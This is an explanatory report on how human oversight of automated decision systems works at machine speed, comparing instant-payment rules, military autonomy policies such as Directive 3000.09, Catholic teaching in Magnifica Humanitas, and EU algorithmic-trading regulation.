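# Meaningful human oversight of automated decision systems operating at machine speed

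## Why fast automated decisions are hard to oversee

Human oversight of automated decision systems means keeping a person able to check, correct or stop software that makes decisions. Banks use such software to block suspicious payments, public agencies use it to assess benefit claims, and armed forces use it to pick out possible targets. Legislators, regulators, generals and church leaders have all asked that people stay in charge of it. Oversight is fairly simple to arrange when the software handles a few cases a day and somebody reads each one, but it gets much harder once decisions take effect faster than anybody can read them.

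An ordinary bank transfer in euros shows why fast automated decisions are hard to oversee. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), banks in the euro area have had to receive instant transfers since January 2025 and send them since October 2025 (Bank of Finland, 2026). According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the payer's bank must immediately check that the money is there, reserve or debit it, and forward the order. The payee's bank must then make the money available within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order.

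A fraud check on an instant transfer has to fit into the few seconds the transfer takes. A person cannot usefully take part, because opening the case, reading the account's history and ringing the customer would take minutes. According to *Instant Payment*, a guide from the Belgian banking federation Febelfin, a payment that the bank holds for a fraud check ends in cancellation. A bank that wanted a person to look properly at every instant transfer would therefore, in practice, end up cancelling them all. The Dutch bank ING tells its business customers that there is less opportunity to review or intervene before the money goes, and advises them to consider whether a given payment needs to be instant.

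The volume of payments also makes oversight hard. According to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*, the Eurosystem's own settlement service handled about 998 million instant payments in euros in 2025, or roughly 32 a second. Card payments are far more numerous. The ECB's *Payments statistics* (2026) reports 47.8 billion in the second half of 2025, or about 3,000 a second. If a reviewer spent thirty seconds on each, some 90,000 reviewers would have to be on duty at all times, examining purchases worth €39 on average. Visa, by contrast, advertises software that evaluates more than 500 attributes of a transaction in about a millisecond. Hiring more reviewers could in principle deal with the volume, but it would not help them meet the ten-second limit.

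### In, on and over the loop

An *automated decision system* is software that selects and carries out an action, or recommends one, without a person working out each case. It need not involve AI. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, includes systems that run on fixed rules or ordinary programmed logic. *Machine speed* is a pace at which decisions take effect before a person could review them one by one, so a system that needs an hour per decision still runs at machine speed if a proper check takes a day. The Straits Times opinion column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* discusses military strikes in which the time from finding a target to hitting it shrinks from hours to minutes or even seconds, and questions how much real-time control a person can then have.

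People usually describe the human role in terms of a loop. A *human in the loop* must act before each decision takes effect. A *human on the loop* watches the system act by itself and can intervene. A *human over the loop* sets aims and limits beforehand and reviews results in aggregate.

Writers use these phrases inconsistently, and some would rather abandon them. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that the image of a loop mixes up information and control. A colleague who keeps you "in the loop" tells you what is going on and normally expects nothing back. In the control loops that engineers build into robots, instructions travel back to the machinery and change what it does. A company that promises to keep staff in the loop could mean either. Wilson and colleagues call exploiting this ambiguity "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

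### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" and try to define them more firmly by what would happen if the person did nothing. If the system could not produce a decision, the person is in the loop and their role is *constitutive*. If it would produce a decision anyway, but the person can prevent, change or override it, the person is on the loop and their role is *corrective*.

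A scale of automation published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000 distinguishes approval from veto. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. On the scale this is one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux argue that the human role changes in kind. This seems right, because a level 5 system stops if the person doesn't respond, while a level 6 system proceeds. At machine speed the person will often be late, so a designer has to choose between those two failures.

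Someone who watches carefully and lets a good decision through is a gate if the process requires their sign-off, even if signing is routine. If no sign-off is required, their watching doesn't affect that decision. Baum and Laux still think it is worth having, because the person would have intervened if the decision had been bad.

They also sort corrective roles by timing. *Synchronous* overseers monitor the system live and can step in at once. *Asynchronous* overseers review logs daily or weekly and correct how the system behaves in future. *Anticipatory* overseers set constraints and authorisations before the system runs. Oversight counts as synchronous if a correction can arrive before the decisions take effect, even if an office holds a day's decisions overnight and releases them after a check. A human over the loop, as defined above, combines anticipatory limits with asynchronous review.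 The review matters because Baum and Laux count a limit as anticipatory control only if somebody can look at how the system behaved and revise the limit. Otherwise, the limit is just part of the system's design.

One person can hold several of these roles at once. In Baum and Laux's example, a car asks its driver to confirm each lane change, so the driver is a gate for lane changes. The car picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is a switch for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or override, so the driver can influence it only in advance, through settings such as how sensitive the brakes are.

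As with the braking, an analyst at a dashboard is too late to stop an instant transfer that has just gone through, though perhaps in time to halt the next thousand. Whoever decided last month which risk score triggers a block had more influence over that transfer than the analyst did. Baum and Laux suggest that limits set in advance may still work where speed, opacity and scale make live supervision unworkable, particularly with AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself), but they leave the full case for this to later work. Such limits may cover only the situations their author thought of.

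### How to approve everything and oversee nothing

A gate, where a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, can be worthless even though it sounds like the safer arrangement. Imagine a clerk who must release every payment that a bank's software has scored, 1,200 of them in an eight-hour shift. That leaves 24 seconds for each. The screen shows a name, an amount and a recommendation. Rejecting a payment requires a written justification, and the clerk's manager tracks throughput, so the clerk approves all 1,200. The clerk is in the loop, because no payment can leave without approval, but the result is the same as if the software had released every payment automatically.

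Baum and Laux deny that such a person is an overseer. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling human involvement with oracle machines. In the theory of computation, an oracle machine is a program that pauses at certain points, puts a question to an outside source and continues with the answer. The paper calls a question "real" only if the answer can lead to more than one possible output, and stopping the program does not count as an output. Someone who can only accept the result or stop the program therefore never receives a real question, which the paper calls *trivial monitoring*.

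The clerk is indispensable on Baum and Laux's account and trivial on that of Chiodo and colleagues, but the two are compatible because they address different questions. Baum and Laux ask whether the system can produce an output without the clerk, while Chiodo and colleagues ask whether the clerk can change that output. "Trivial" may be too harsh, though, because Chiodo and colleagues allow that stopping a process may be crucial to safety, and at machine speed stopping it may be all a person can do.

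Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many readers take it to require a human somewhere in the chain. A clerk who rubber-stamps decisions might satisfy that wording. Wilson and colleagues add that the protection no longer applies once a person takes part, and that those affected may learn very little about what the person did. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead calls for effective human oversight of high-risk systems, which Baum and Laux interpret as requiring someone with the preparation and position to intervene. They conclude that such a person may protect people better than perfunctory human approval does.

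Baum and Laux go further and hold that oversight is always a corrective role. This follows from their definition of an overseer, which is narrower than ordinary usage. Most people would say that a clerk with an hour per case, the whole file and full freedom to refuse was overseeing the system. Baum and Laux accept that one person may be both gate and overseer, but they warn that people who help run a process tend to lose critical distance from it.

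### What makes oversight meaningful

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Oversight is *meaningful* when this involvement improves the quality of the decisions and is more than a formality or symbolic gesture, which requires that the operator have both the power and the position to monitor in substance. It is *effective* when it tangibly improves outcomes by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness, and making decisions better, more reliable and more accountable. The EDPS disclaims any legal interpretation, so these definitions do not settle what a statute means.

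The two definitions overlap a good deal, and both depend on results, which an organisation can establish only after the system has been running for a while. A definition that somebody can check earlier is more useful for design. From here on, *meaningful oversight* means oversight by someone with the time, information, competence and authority to change the outcome. An inspector could check for all four before the system makes its first decision. The imaginary clerk lacks time and information, and arguably authority too, given the manager.

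The EDPS's approach is in tension with Baum and Laux's interest in advance limits. The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight, which it considers the most consequential kind because an operator can still step in before the output takes effect. With an instant transfer, the operator has almost no chance to do so. The bank must either give up on meaningful oversight of instant transfers or have people make their judgments earlier and accept that nobody will judge the individual case in time.

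Oversight is also difficult for reasons other than speed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, that current AI agents offer almost none of the mechanisms an overseer would need, and that long use of automation erodes the skills that oversight requires. If they are right, an overseer who starts with all four qualities may have lost some competence a year later.

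Fast automated decisions are hard to oversee partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. This bias can turn a recommendation into a decision in effect. The EDPS therefore advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat that system as if it made the decisions by itself. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) raises the related concern that, as human-review duties spread through US state law, policymakers will mistake human presence for human judgment.

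An *escalation path* is the fixed route by which a case or an alarm reaches a person with authority to decide, including what happens if nobody answers. Under the rules for instant transfers, as summarised in Lexgo's *Publication in the Official Journal of the European Union of the regulation*, a payer's bank that gets no confirmation within ten seconds must immediately put the payer's account back as it was. An alarm that goes to a person needs an equally definite default for when nobody answers.

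*Explainability* is the degree to which a person can learn, in usable form, why a system produced a given output. Whether an explanation is usable depends partly on how much time the person has. A full account of 500 attributes might suit an auditor but be no help to someone with 24 seconds.

*Data continuity* means an unbroken, time-ordered chain of data from input through decision to effect, available both to the person taking over and to a later investigator. This report uses the term as a convenient label for requirements that the various documents call logging, traceability, provenance or record-keeping. It groups them because the two users have different needs, and a log that satisfies an investigator next month may be useless to someone who must take over within a minute.

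### Who sets the requirements, and with what force

Armed forces, financial regulators, religious bodies, businesses and those who write rules for businesses have all set out what oversight should involve. Their texts are not equally binding, so the same "must" can have very different consequences from one text to another.

Binding law is the strongest kind of rule. If a bank ignores the instant payments regulation, for example, its supervisor can act. Financial regulators rely heavily on binding rules, although they also issue guidance that carries less weight. For businesses, the GDPR and the AI Act are law, but many technical standards and risk frameworks are voluntary. These bind a company only if it adopts them, signs a contract that includes them, or falls under a law that makes them compulsory. Public authorities can also publish voluntary guidance, as the EDPS did with its *TechDispatch*.

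Officers must follow military policy and can face discipline through the chain of command if they don't, but the ministry that wrote the policy can usually rewrite it, and outsiders generally cannot enforce it. The laws of war bind states separately. The best-known phrase in this area, "meaningful human control", still has no agreed definition and no place in existing humanitarian law. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

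No inspectors or fines enforce moral teaching. A church can instruct its own members and try to persuade everybody else, but a bank or an army can ignore it without legal consequence. Religious bodies are freer, however, to ask whether a person ought to hand over a particular decision at all, a question that payment rules never address.

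## What armed forces and religious bodies require

Some of the weapons that armed forces have can already find and attack a target without further instructions, so armed forces must settle which decisions a person may hand over. The United States has published unusually detailed rules on this, chiefly the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

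### What the American directive allows

The directive does not require a human in the loop, so that phrase does not mean that a person must approve every shot. The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator, and it sets out how officials approve such systems. Before the current version was released, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told reporters that it does not prohibit any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

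According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of Congress, the US government holds that the "appropriate" level of human judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. People exercise this judgement by taking part in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and they need not control it manually. The directive fits this reading because it requires senior officials to verify, before development, that the design leaves room for judgement in planning and using the weapon. A commander who decides to switch on a system over a stretch of sea might satisfy the directive hours before the system picks a target, so a human over the loop can be enough.

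A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. If an operator selects a particular formation of tanks, a munition sent against it is semi-autonomous, even if the munition times its own attack. A munition sent to destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a type of target is not a specific group.

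The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must generally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research joins them for the decision to develop, and the under secretary for acquisition for the decision to field. Among other things, they check test plans or results, legal reviews, whether operators can switch functions off, and whether engagements stay within set limits of time and area. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Beyond the laws of war, which apply to every weapon, the directive mainly forbids fielding such a weapon without the required approvals or using it outside them. With those approvals, the directive allows the department to field an autonomous weapon that kills people.

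The department does not require senior review for the weapons that leave people the least time to act, provided they are used only for narrow defensive tasks. One exemption covers weapons that defend staffed bases, or vessels and vehicles with people aboard, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. The weapon may select and engage targets by itself if an operator supervises it and can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. It may engage only materiel, such as an incoming missile, and may not select people as targets. In military usage, however, "materiel" includes aircraft and ships, which may have people in them. A similar exemption covers the defence of drones and uncrewed vessels.

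The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. A program that only recommends targets could fall outside it, even if staff accept nearly every recommendation. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the whole "kill chain" should itself count as a weapon system, including the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. This seems sensible, because requiring a person to approve a drone strike gives little protection if that person has only the software's output to identify the target.

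It is also unclear how closely the department follows its guidance on AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, which has less force than a directive, and some of the projects were at an early stage, but human oversight still depends on someone being assigned to supervise the system.

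### Oversight, judgement and control

Other governments use different terms. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares several of these terms in an article on the standard a commander must meet when an AI system recommends a strike.

The British rules for military AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (2024), call for "appropriate human oversight". An earlier policy paper, *Ambitious, safe, responsible* (2022), promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". The British government regards weapons that identify, select and attack targets without such involvement as unacceptable. This wording is stricter than that of the American directive, which rules out no category of weapon, but the British policy says the involvement could be either real-time supervision or setting the system's operating parameters beforehand. If setting parameters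 is enough, a British commander could delegate about as much to a weapon as an American one.

NATO's *Principles of Responsible Use of AI in Defence*, adopted in 2021, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The quoted phrase also appears in the US Department of Defense's 2020 AI principles. In both documents it applies to the development and use of any AI, including software that schedules maintenance, and not specifically to decisions about the use of force. NATO's principles do not ban any weapon, and each ally is responsible for turning them into orders for its own forces.

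In September 2025, forty-two states went further by advocating "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. "Control" is a stricter standard than "judgement", because a commander can exercise judgement during planning and then have no further influence, whereas control suggests that somebody can still affect what the weapon does. States have never agreed on a definition, so it is hard to say how much stricter it is. It could mean that a person must decide on each attack, or only that the targets, place and duration must be tightly limited, which would permit much of what the British policy permits. The statement is a negotiating position and does not bind even the states that made it.

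According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and that restricts the rest. Such a treaty could allow an automatic gun that shoots down missiles, but it would ban a drone that hunts for soldiers by itself, which American officials could in principle approve under Directive 3000.09.

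The Cove describes the American, British and NATO formulas as closely related, because commanders under all of them answer to the same body of law. They must distinguish military targets from civilians (distinction), avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage (proportionality) and take feasible steps to spare civilians (precaution). The formulas differ in the procedure, training and auditing they imply, which can matter a good deal in practice. In the article's scenario, an Australian commander has ninety seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's model has recommended, and the commander's lawyer has thirty seconds to advise. The commander asks whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies. Australia has not published an operational standard, so according to the article, its commanders in practice follow whichever standard the ally built into the tool.

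### Machines that start the action

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, while a separate doctrine on joint targeting sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved a revision of the targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, and Bloomberg News obtained a copy and reported on it in June. The revision describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, and envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms introduced earlier, the person would change from a gate to a switch, and the action would go ahead if the person did nothing.

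The new chapter is about the future of targeting, and Bloomberg does not describe it as authorising any particular system. According to the chapter, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require" American forces to adopt completely autonomous systems. It also cautions that the military must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and that AI-enhanced decisions raise serious moral and legal dilemmas and need unambiguous ethical guidelines. The doctrine does not provide those guidelines. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting adds that automation does not replace human thinking, and that commanders stay responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of operations and for obeying the law of war.

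These cautions are in tension with the reason for the change. According to the doctrine, AI can take in and analyse far more intelligence than people can, and far faster. This makes the software useful, but it also means a person monitoring it cannot redo its analysis before it acts. Telling commanders not to over-rely on the output helps only if they have some other way to check it.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This reply can be true without contradicting the doctrine, because it describes the present and the chapter is about the future. It is also a stronger commitment than anything in Directive 3000.09. But a statement to a journalist is not binding, and the department did not define a "critical" decision. If it counted choosing one target out of hundreds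 as routine, the assurance would cover very little.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in the Russian-language outlet RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"). The Pentagon does not appear to have published one since, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy on autonomous weapons.

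The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version might contain. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and be consistent with a general policy of faster adoption and fewer barriers. AI systems must be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A system with a human on the loop would meet that definition, and perhaps so would one whose results somebody reviewed the next day. The memorandum does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not direct the Pentagon to drop it.

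The memorandum also bars any company from being able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's approval. The provision followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had sought contractual assurances that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use the models in any way the Pentagon deemed lawful. One can reasonably argue that elected governments, rather than their suppliers, should set such limits. But the content of the directive then matters more, because a supplier's refusal would no longer be a safeguard.

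### The Geneva compromise

International law might eventually settle the matter for everybody, but governments still disagree widely. The UN's expert group was drafting rules for autonomous weapons at a session in Geneva that ended on 4 September 2026. American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours at the end of the session removing parts of the draft, according to three people who spoke to the Washington Post. They removed the requirements that such weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a duty to consider ethics, and a provision that a person must check AI-selected targets before an attack.

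RTVI relays the Post's observation that the deleted points resemble the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09. The resemblance is close on reliability, which the directive covers at length, but weaker on the human check. Requiring a person to check every AI-selected target before an attack would have put a human in the loop, which the directive has never done. On this point, American diplomats were defending their existing policy rather than abandoning it. In Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the South Korean newspaper more broadly that Washington tends to prefer voluntary guidance to binding rules when it wants to keep a military or technological lead.

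The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, met in Geneva. After five days, in the early hours of 21 November, governments agreed that experts would spend two years drawing up an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether it will be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries supported a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. The mandate is to "develop" an instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate".

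Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding treaty remained open. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Both descriptions seem fair. Governments have agreed to draft a text for the first time in more than ten years of discussion, but no treaty yet specifically requires a person to check what an autonomous weapon is about to attack.

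### From the Rome Call to *Magnifica Humanitas*

The Catholic Church has moved in the other direction, from broad principles towards specific prohibitions. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body concerned with bioethics, signed the *Rome Call for AI Ethics* with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. The signatories endorsed six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. They also proposed a "duty of explanation", so that people could learn the criteria and purpose behind an algorithm's decisions. The Call has no section on weapons, and its principles would apply equally to a loan application and an air strike.

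At the G7 summit in June 2024, Pope Francis called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Two Vatican departments repeated this in *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note of January 2025. One reason they gave is that machines lack the human capacity for moral judgement. Another is that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, which weakens the principle that war is a last resort.

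Leo XIV (2026) gave the teaching more weight by putting it in an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. Ascension Press' *5 Key Paragraphs from Pope Leo XIV’s Magnifica Humanitas* explains that an encyclical is the highest ordinary form of papal teaching, well above a note from two departments, and that this is the first one entirely about AI. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour.

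Most of the material on oversight is in paragraphs 102–107 and 197–200. Leo XIV rules out entrusting lethal or irreversible decisions to machines. He sets three criteria: personal responsibility, time for moral judgement and the protection of civilians. He also requires that people be able to reconstruct how a decision was made.

The encyclical and the military texts largely agree on personal responsibility. NATO wants clear human responsibility, and the American targeting doctrine holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. But an army can assign responsibility to someone who had no real chance to decide. A commander who approves a strike after a few seconds, based on a score on a screen, is as answerable as one who studied the file for an hour. The encyclical also requires time for judgement, which avoids this problem.

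The military texts have no counterpart to that second criterion. Directive 3000.09 limits how long an engagement may last, but neither it nor the British, NATO or "meaningful human control" formulas, as quoted in The Cove, set a minimum time for a person to think. A designer who wanted to follow the encyclical would have to make the criterion measurable, and the Church is unlikely to supply the figure. Leo said when he presented the text on 25 May that the Church has no technical answers (*Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

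Protecting civilians is already a legal duty under the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution, so here the encyclical mostly reinforces existing law. Reconstruction also has a rough military equivalent in the American directive, which requires data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. But those personnel work for the department, and the directive gives no access to a family that wants to know why a missile hit its house. Who a reconstruction is for affects what records an army has to keep, whatever technical means it uses to keep them.

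The word "irreversible" may turn out to be the most demanding in the passage. A ban limited to lethal decisions would miss the destruction of an empty power station, which kills nobody directly but cannot be quickly undone and might lead to deaths in a nearby hospital. Read literally, though, "irreversible" covers a huge number of decisions, since an interceptor that has hit a missile cannot be called back. The rule also has to depend on how grave the consequences are, or it would forbid almost any automated defence.

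In his address Leo also spoke of "very troubling voices" about weapons that are practically beyond human control. He said AI needs to be "disarmed", by which he meant freed from the logic of domination, exclusion and death, and he compared this to the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament. But he also told his listeners not to fear AI, and most of the address is about what people might build with it.

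### Other religious bodies

Other religious bodies have taken positions on AI, but at least two of the best-known texts do not address speed. The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention in the United States, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in 2019. Its article on war is more favourable to the military than Leo is, and accepts that AI may reduce loss of life and better protect non-combatants. However, it denies that people can delegate moral culpability in war to AI, and it requires human oversight or review of any lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables.

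The statement does not specify how long a review should take or whether it must come before the strike. A commander could claim to have exercised oversight after glancing at a recommendation for five seconds, and an officer could claim to have carried out a review after reading the logs the following week. The intent may well have been more serious, but the wording gives an army no reason to slow down.

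The other text is the Rome Call, which became an interfaith document. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed it in January 2023, and leaders from eleven world religions met in Hiroshima in July 2024 to commit to it. The choice of city linked the document to war, but its six principles are still those the Vatican and its partners wrote in 2020 for AI in general. A system that decided in a thousandth of a second could satisfy all six if it were reliable and fair and somebody could explain the decision later. *Magnifica Humanitas* differs from the other religious texts by requiring time for judgement.

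### Whether speed can justify delegating force

The military case for speed is strongest in defence. A missile that comes over the horizon 20 kilometres from a ship at 300 metres a second will arrive in just over a minute. If six arrive together, a crew that approved each interception separately might well die before it finished. Declining to automate is also a decision with lethal and irreversible results, and commanders have a duty to protect the people under them.

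American leaders also claim more broadly that speed wins wars. Hegseth complained in September 2026 that war was moving faster than the military's own procedures, as reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He was announcing an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's drone efforts, which is due to begin operating by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. According to the targeting doctrine, AI is also expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. The Congressional Research Service notes that some defence leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. On this view, an army that pauses for moral reflection will lose to one that does not, and the values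 that led it to pause will be defeated too.

Faster machines may also help civilians. The doctrine envisages AI corroborating a target by comparing data from several platforms. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg News that an automated check against public maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. This is a good argument for fast software, but it doesn't show that the decision to strike should be fast too. In the map example, the software checks quickly, and a person then considers the specific anomalies it found.

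The religious case starts from the idea that someone deciding whether to kill must consider the particular people in front of them, who may include a medic, a child or someone trying to surrender. If *Antiqua et Nova* is right that machines lack the capacity for such moral judgement, making them faster does not provide it. A person without time to use that capacity is not much better able to judge. The concern about war becoming easier also applies, because a force that can find and strike a thousand targets in a day has less reason to hesitate before starting.

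Much of the time pressure in war is also self-imposed. According to the Washington Post, American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 90 seconds. They were not forced into that pace by incoming missiles. Commanders can have good reasons to strike quickly, such as keeping surprise or hitting a mobile launcher before it moves, but a building will usually still be there in an hour. The argument about a ship facing an incoming missile therefore gives very little support to an attacker who chose the pace.

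The best military reply is that people can make moral judgements in advance. A captain who switches on an automatic defence for two hours, in an empty stretch of sea and only against objects flying at missile speed, has thought about who might get hurt and has good grounds for expecting that nobody will. The captain has probably judged better than someone could with ten seconds to decide, so it would be strange to call this an abdication of conscience. The Department of Defense also accepts some risk as unavoidable. Its directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets.

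Defenders of the encyclical can accept much of this but answer that judging in advance works only where the situation is predictable. Over open water, almost anything that behaves like an attacking missile is one. In a town, a person carrying something long and metallic might be a fighter or a plumber, and no commander can know which the day before. The more a decision depends on facts that emerge only at the moment of attack, the less an earlier judgement covers it. On this argument, speed can justify letting a machine intercept a missile with nobody aboard, but not letting it choose which people to kill. That line is close to the one in the American exemptions, which are restricted to defence and to materiel. The disagreement is about decisions outside those exemptions, where Directive 3000.09 requires senior approval and Leo XIV forbids the delegation outright.

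The argument from competitors is harder to answer, since one side's restraint does not slow the other side down. The Holy See and the ICRC would answer it with a treaty that bound both sides. The United States and Russia have resisted one, which weakens their claim that the race leaves them no choice, because they are helping to keep it going. However, they have a serious point about verification. Inspectors can count missiles, but the only difference between a drone that waits for a person's approval and one that does not may be a software setting, which its owner can change overnight.

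## What financial regulators and business rules require

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires investment firms to put people in charge of approving, limiting and monitoring the software that places orders on financial markets, but nobody has to approve each order. Software that makes decisions about individuals, such as whether somebody gets a loan, comes under different rules, which can entitle the applicant to have a person look at the case.

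### Who answers for a trading algorithm

Suppose a firm builds an algorithm that buys and sells shares in response to small price movements. Under RTS 6, the firm needs a clear method for developing and testing it, and must set limits in advance on things like the number and value of orders. A person designated by senior management must authorise the launch and any substantial update. Once authorised, the algorithm can send thousands of orders without anyone approving them individually.

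A firm that trades by algorithm must employ enough staff who know the software, the trading strategy, the methods of monitoring and testing, and the law. Compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the rules, need only a general understanding of how the algorithms work, but they must stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical detail. If they cannot operate the kill function themselves, they must at all times be able to reach someone who can. Risk and compliance staff need enough authority to challenge the traders when trading becomes disorderly or looks like market abuse.

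These provisions cover competence and authority, two of the four requirements of meaningful oversight. They cannot give anyone time to consider an individual order, so people have to apply their judgement to the algorithm and its limits.

The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function that does not report to that trader must both monitor its trading in real time. The second monitor is a sensible precaution because a trader whose algorithm is making money has a reason to leave it running. Each year, the firm must also review its algorithms and how it governs them. The risk managers write a validation report, the internal auditors (if the firm has any) audit it, and senior management approves it. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for meeting these requirements.

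RTS 6 does require a person to approve an individual trade in one situation, when the firm's own controls have blocked an order and the firm still wants to send it. The risk managers must verify the order and a designated individual must authorise it. The firm may override its controls this way only in exceptional circumstances, so the designated individual should have few enough cases to give each one proper attention.

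Most of these duties fall on the firm rather than the people it appoints. RTS 6 requires somebody to authorise the algorithm, but does not specify what that person must examine first or what happens to them if the algorithm misbehaves. The United States is stricter about designers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers, requires the people primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying an equity trading algorithm to pass an exam and register as securities traders. A programmer at a brokerage can therefore be personally answerable to FINRA for an algorithm that somebody else switches on.

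ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets supervisor, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that trading is algorithmic if a computer determined the price, timing, quantity or any other parameter of an order, even if a person approved the order. ESMA therefore rejects an argument that might be made by firms whose traders authorise orders before they go out, which is that this approval takes them outside the rules because the legal definition of algorithmic trading refers to "limited or no human intervention". Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is outside the definition, as long as the execution isn't algorithmic either. ESMA's reading seems right, because otherwise a firm could avoid the required testing and limits by having someone approve each order.

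### What the regulators say about AI

RTS 6 does not specifically address AI, and ESMA mostly applies the existing duties to it. For example, ESMA reasons that because compliance staff must have a general understanding of the algorithms, the algorithms should be explainable, and firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. That inference is a stretch, because a compliance officer could understand in general how a neural network trades without knowing why it sold a particular share.

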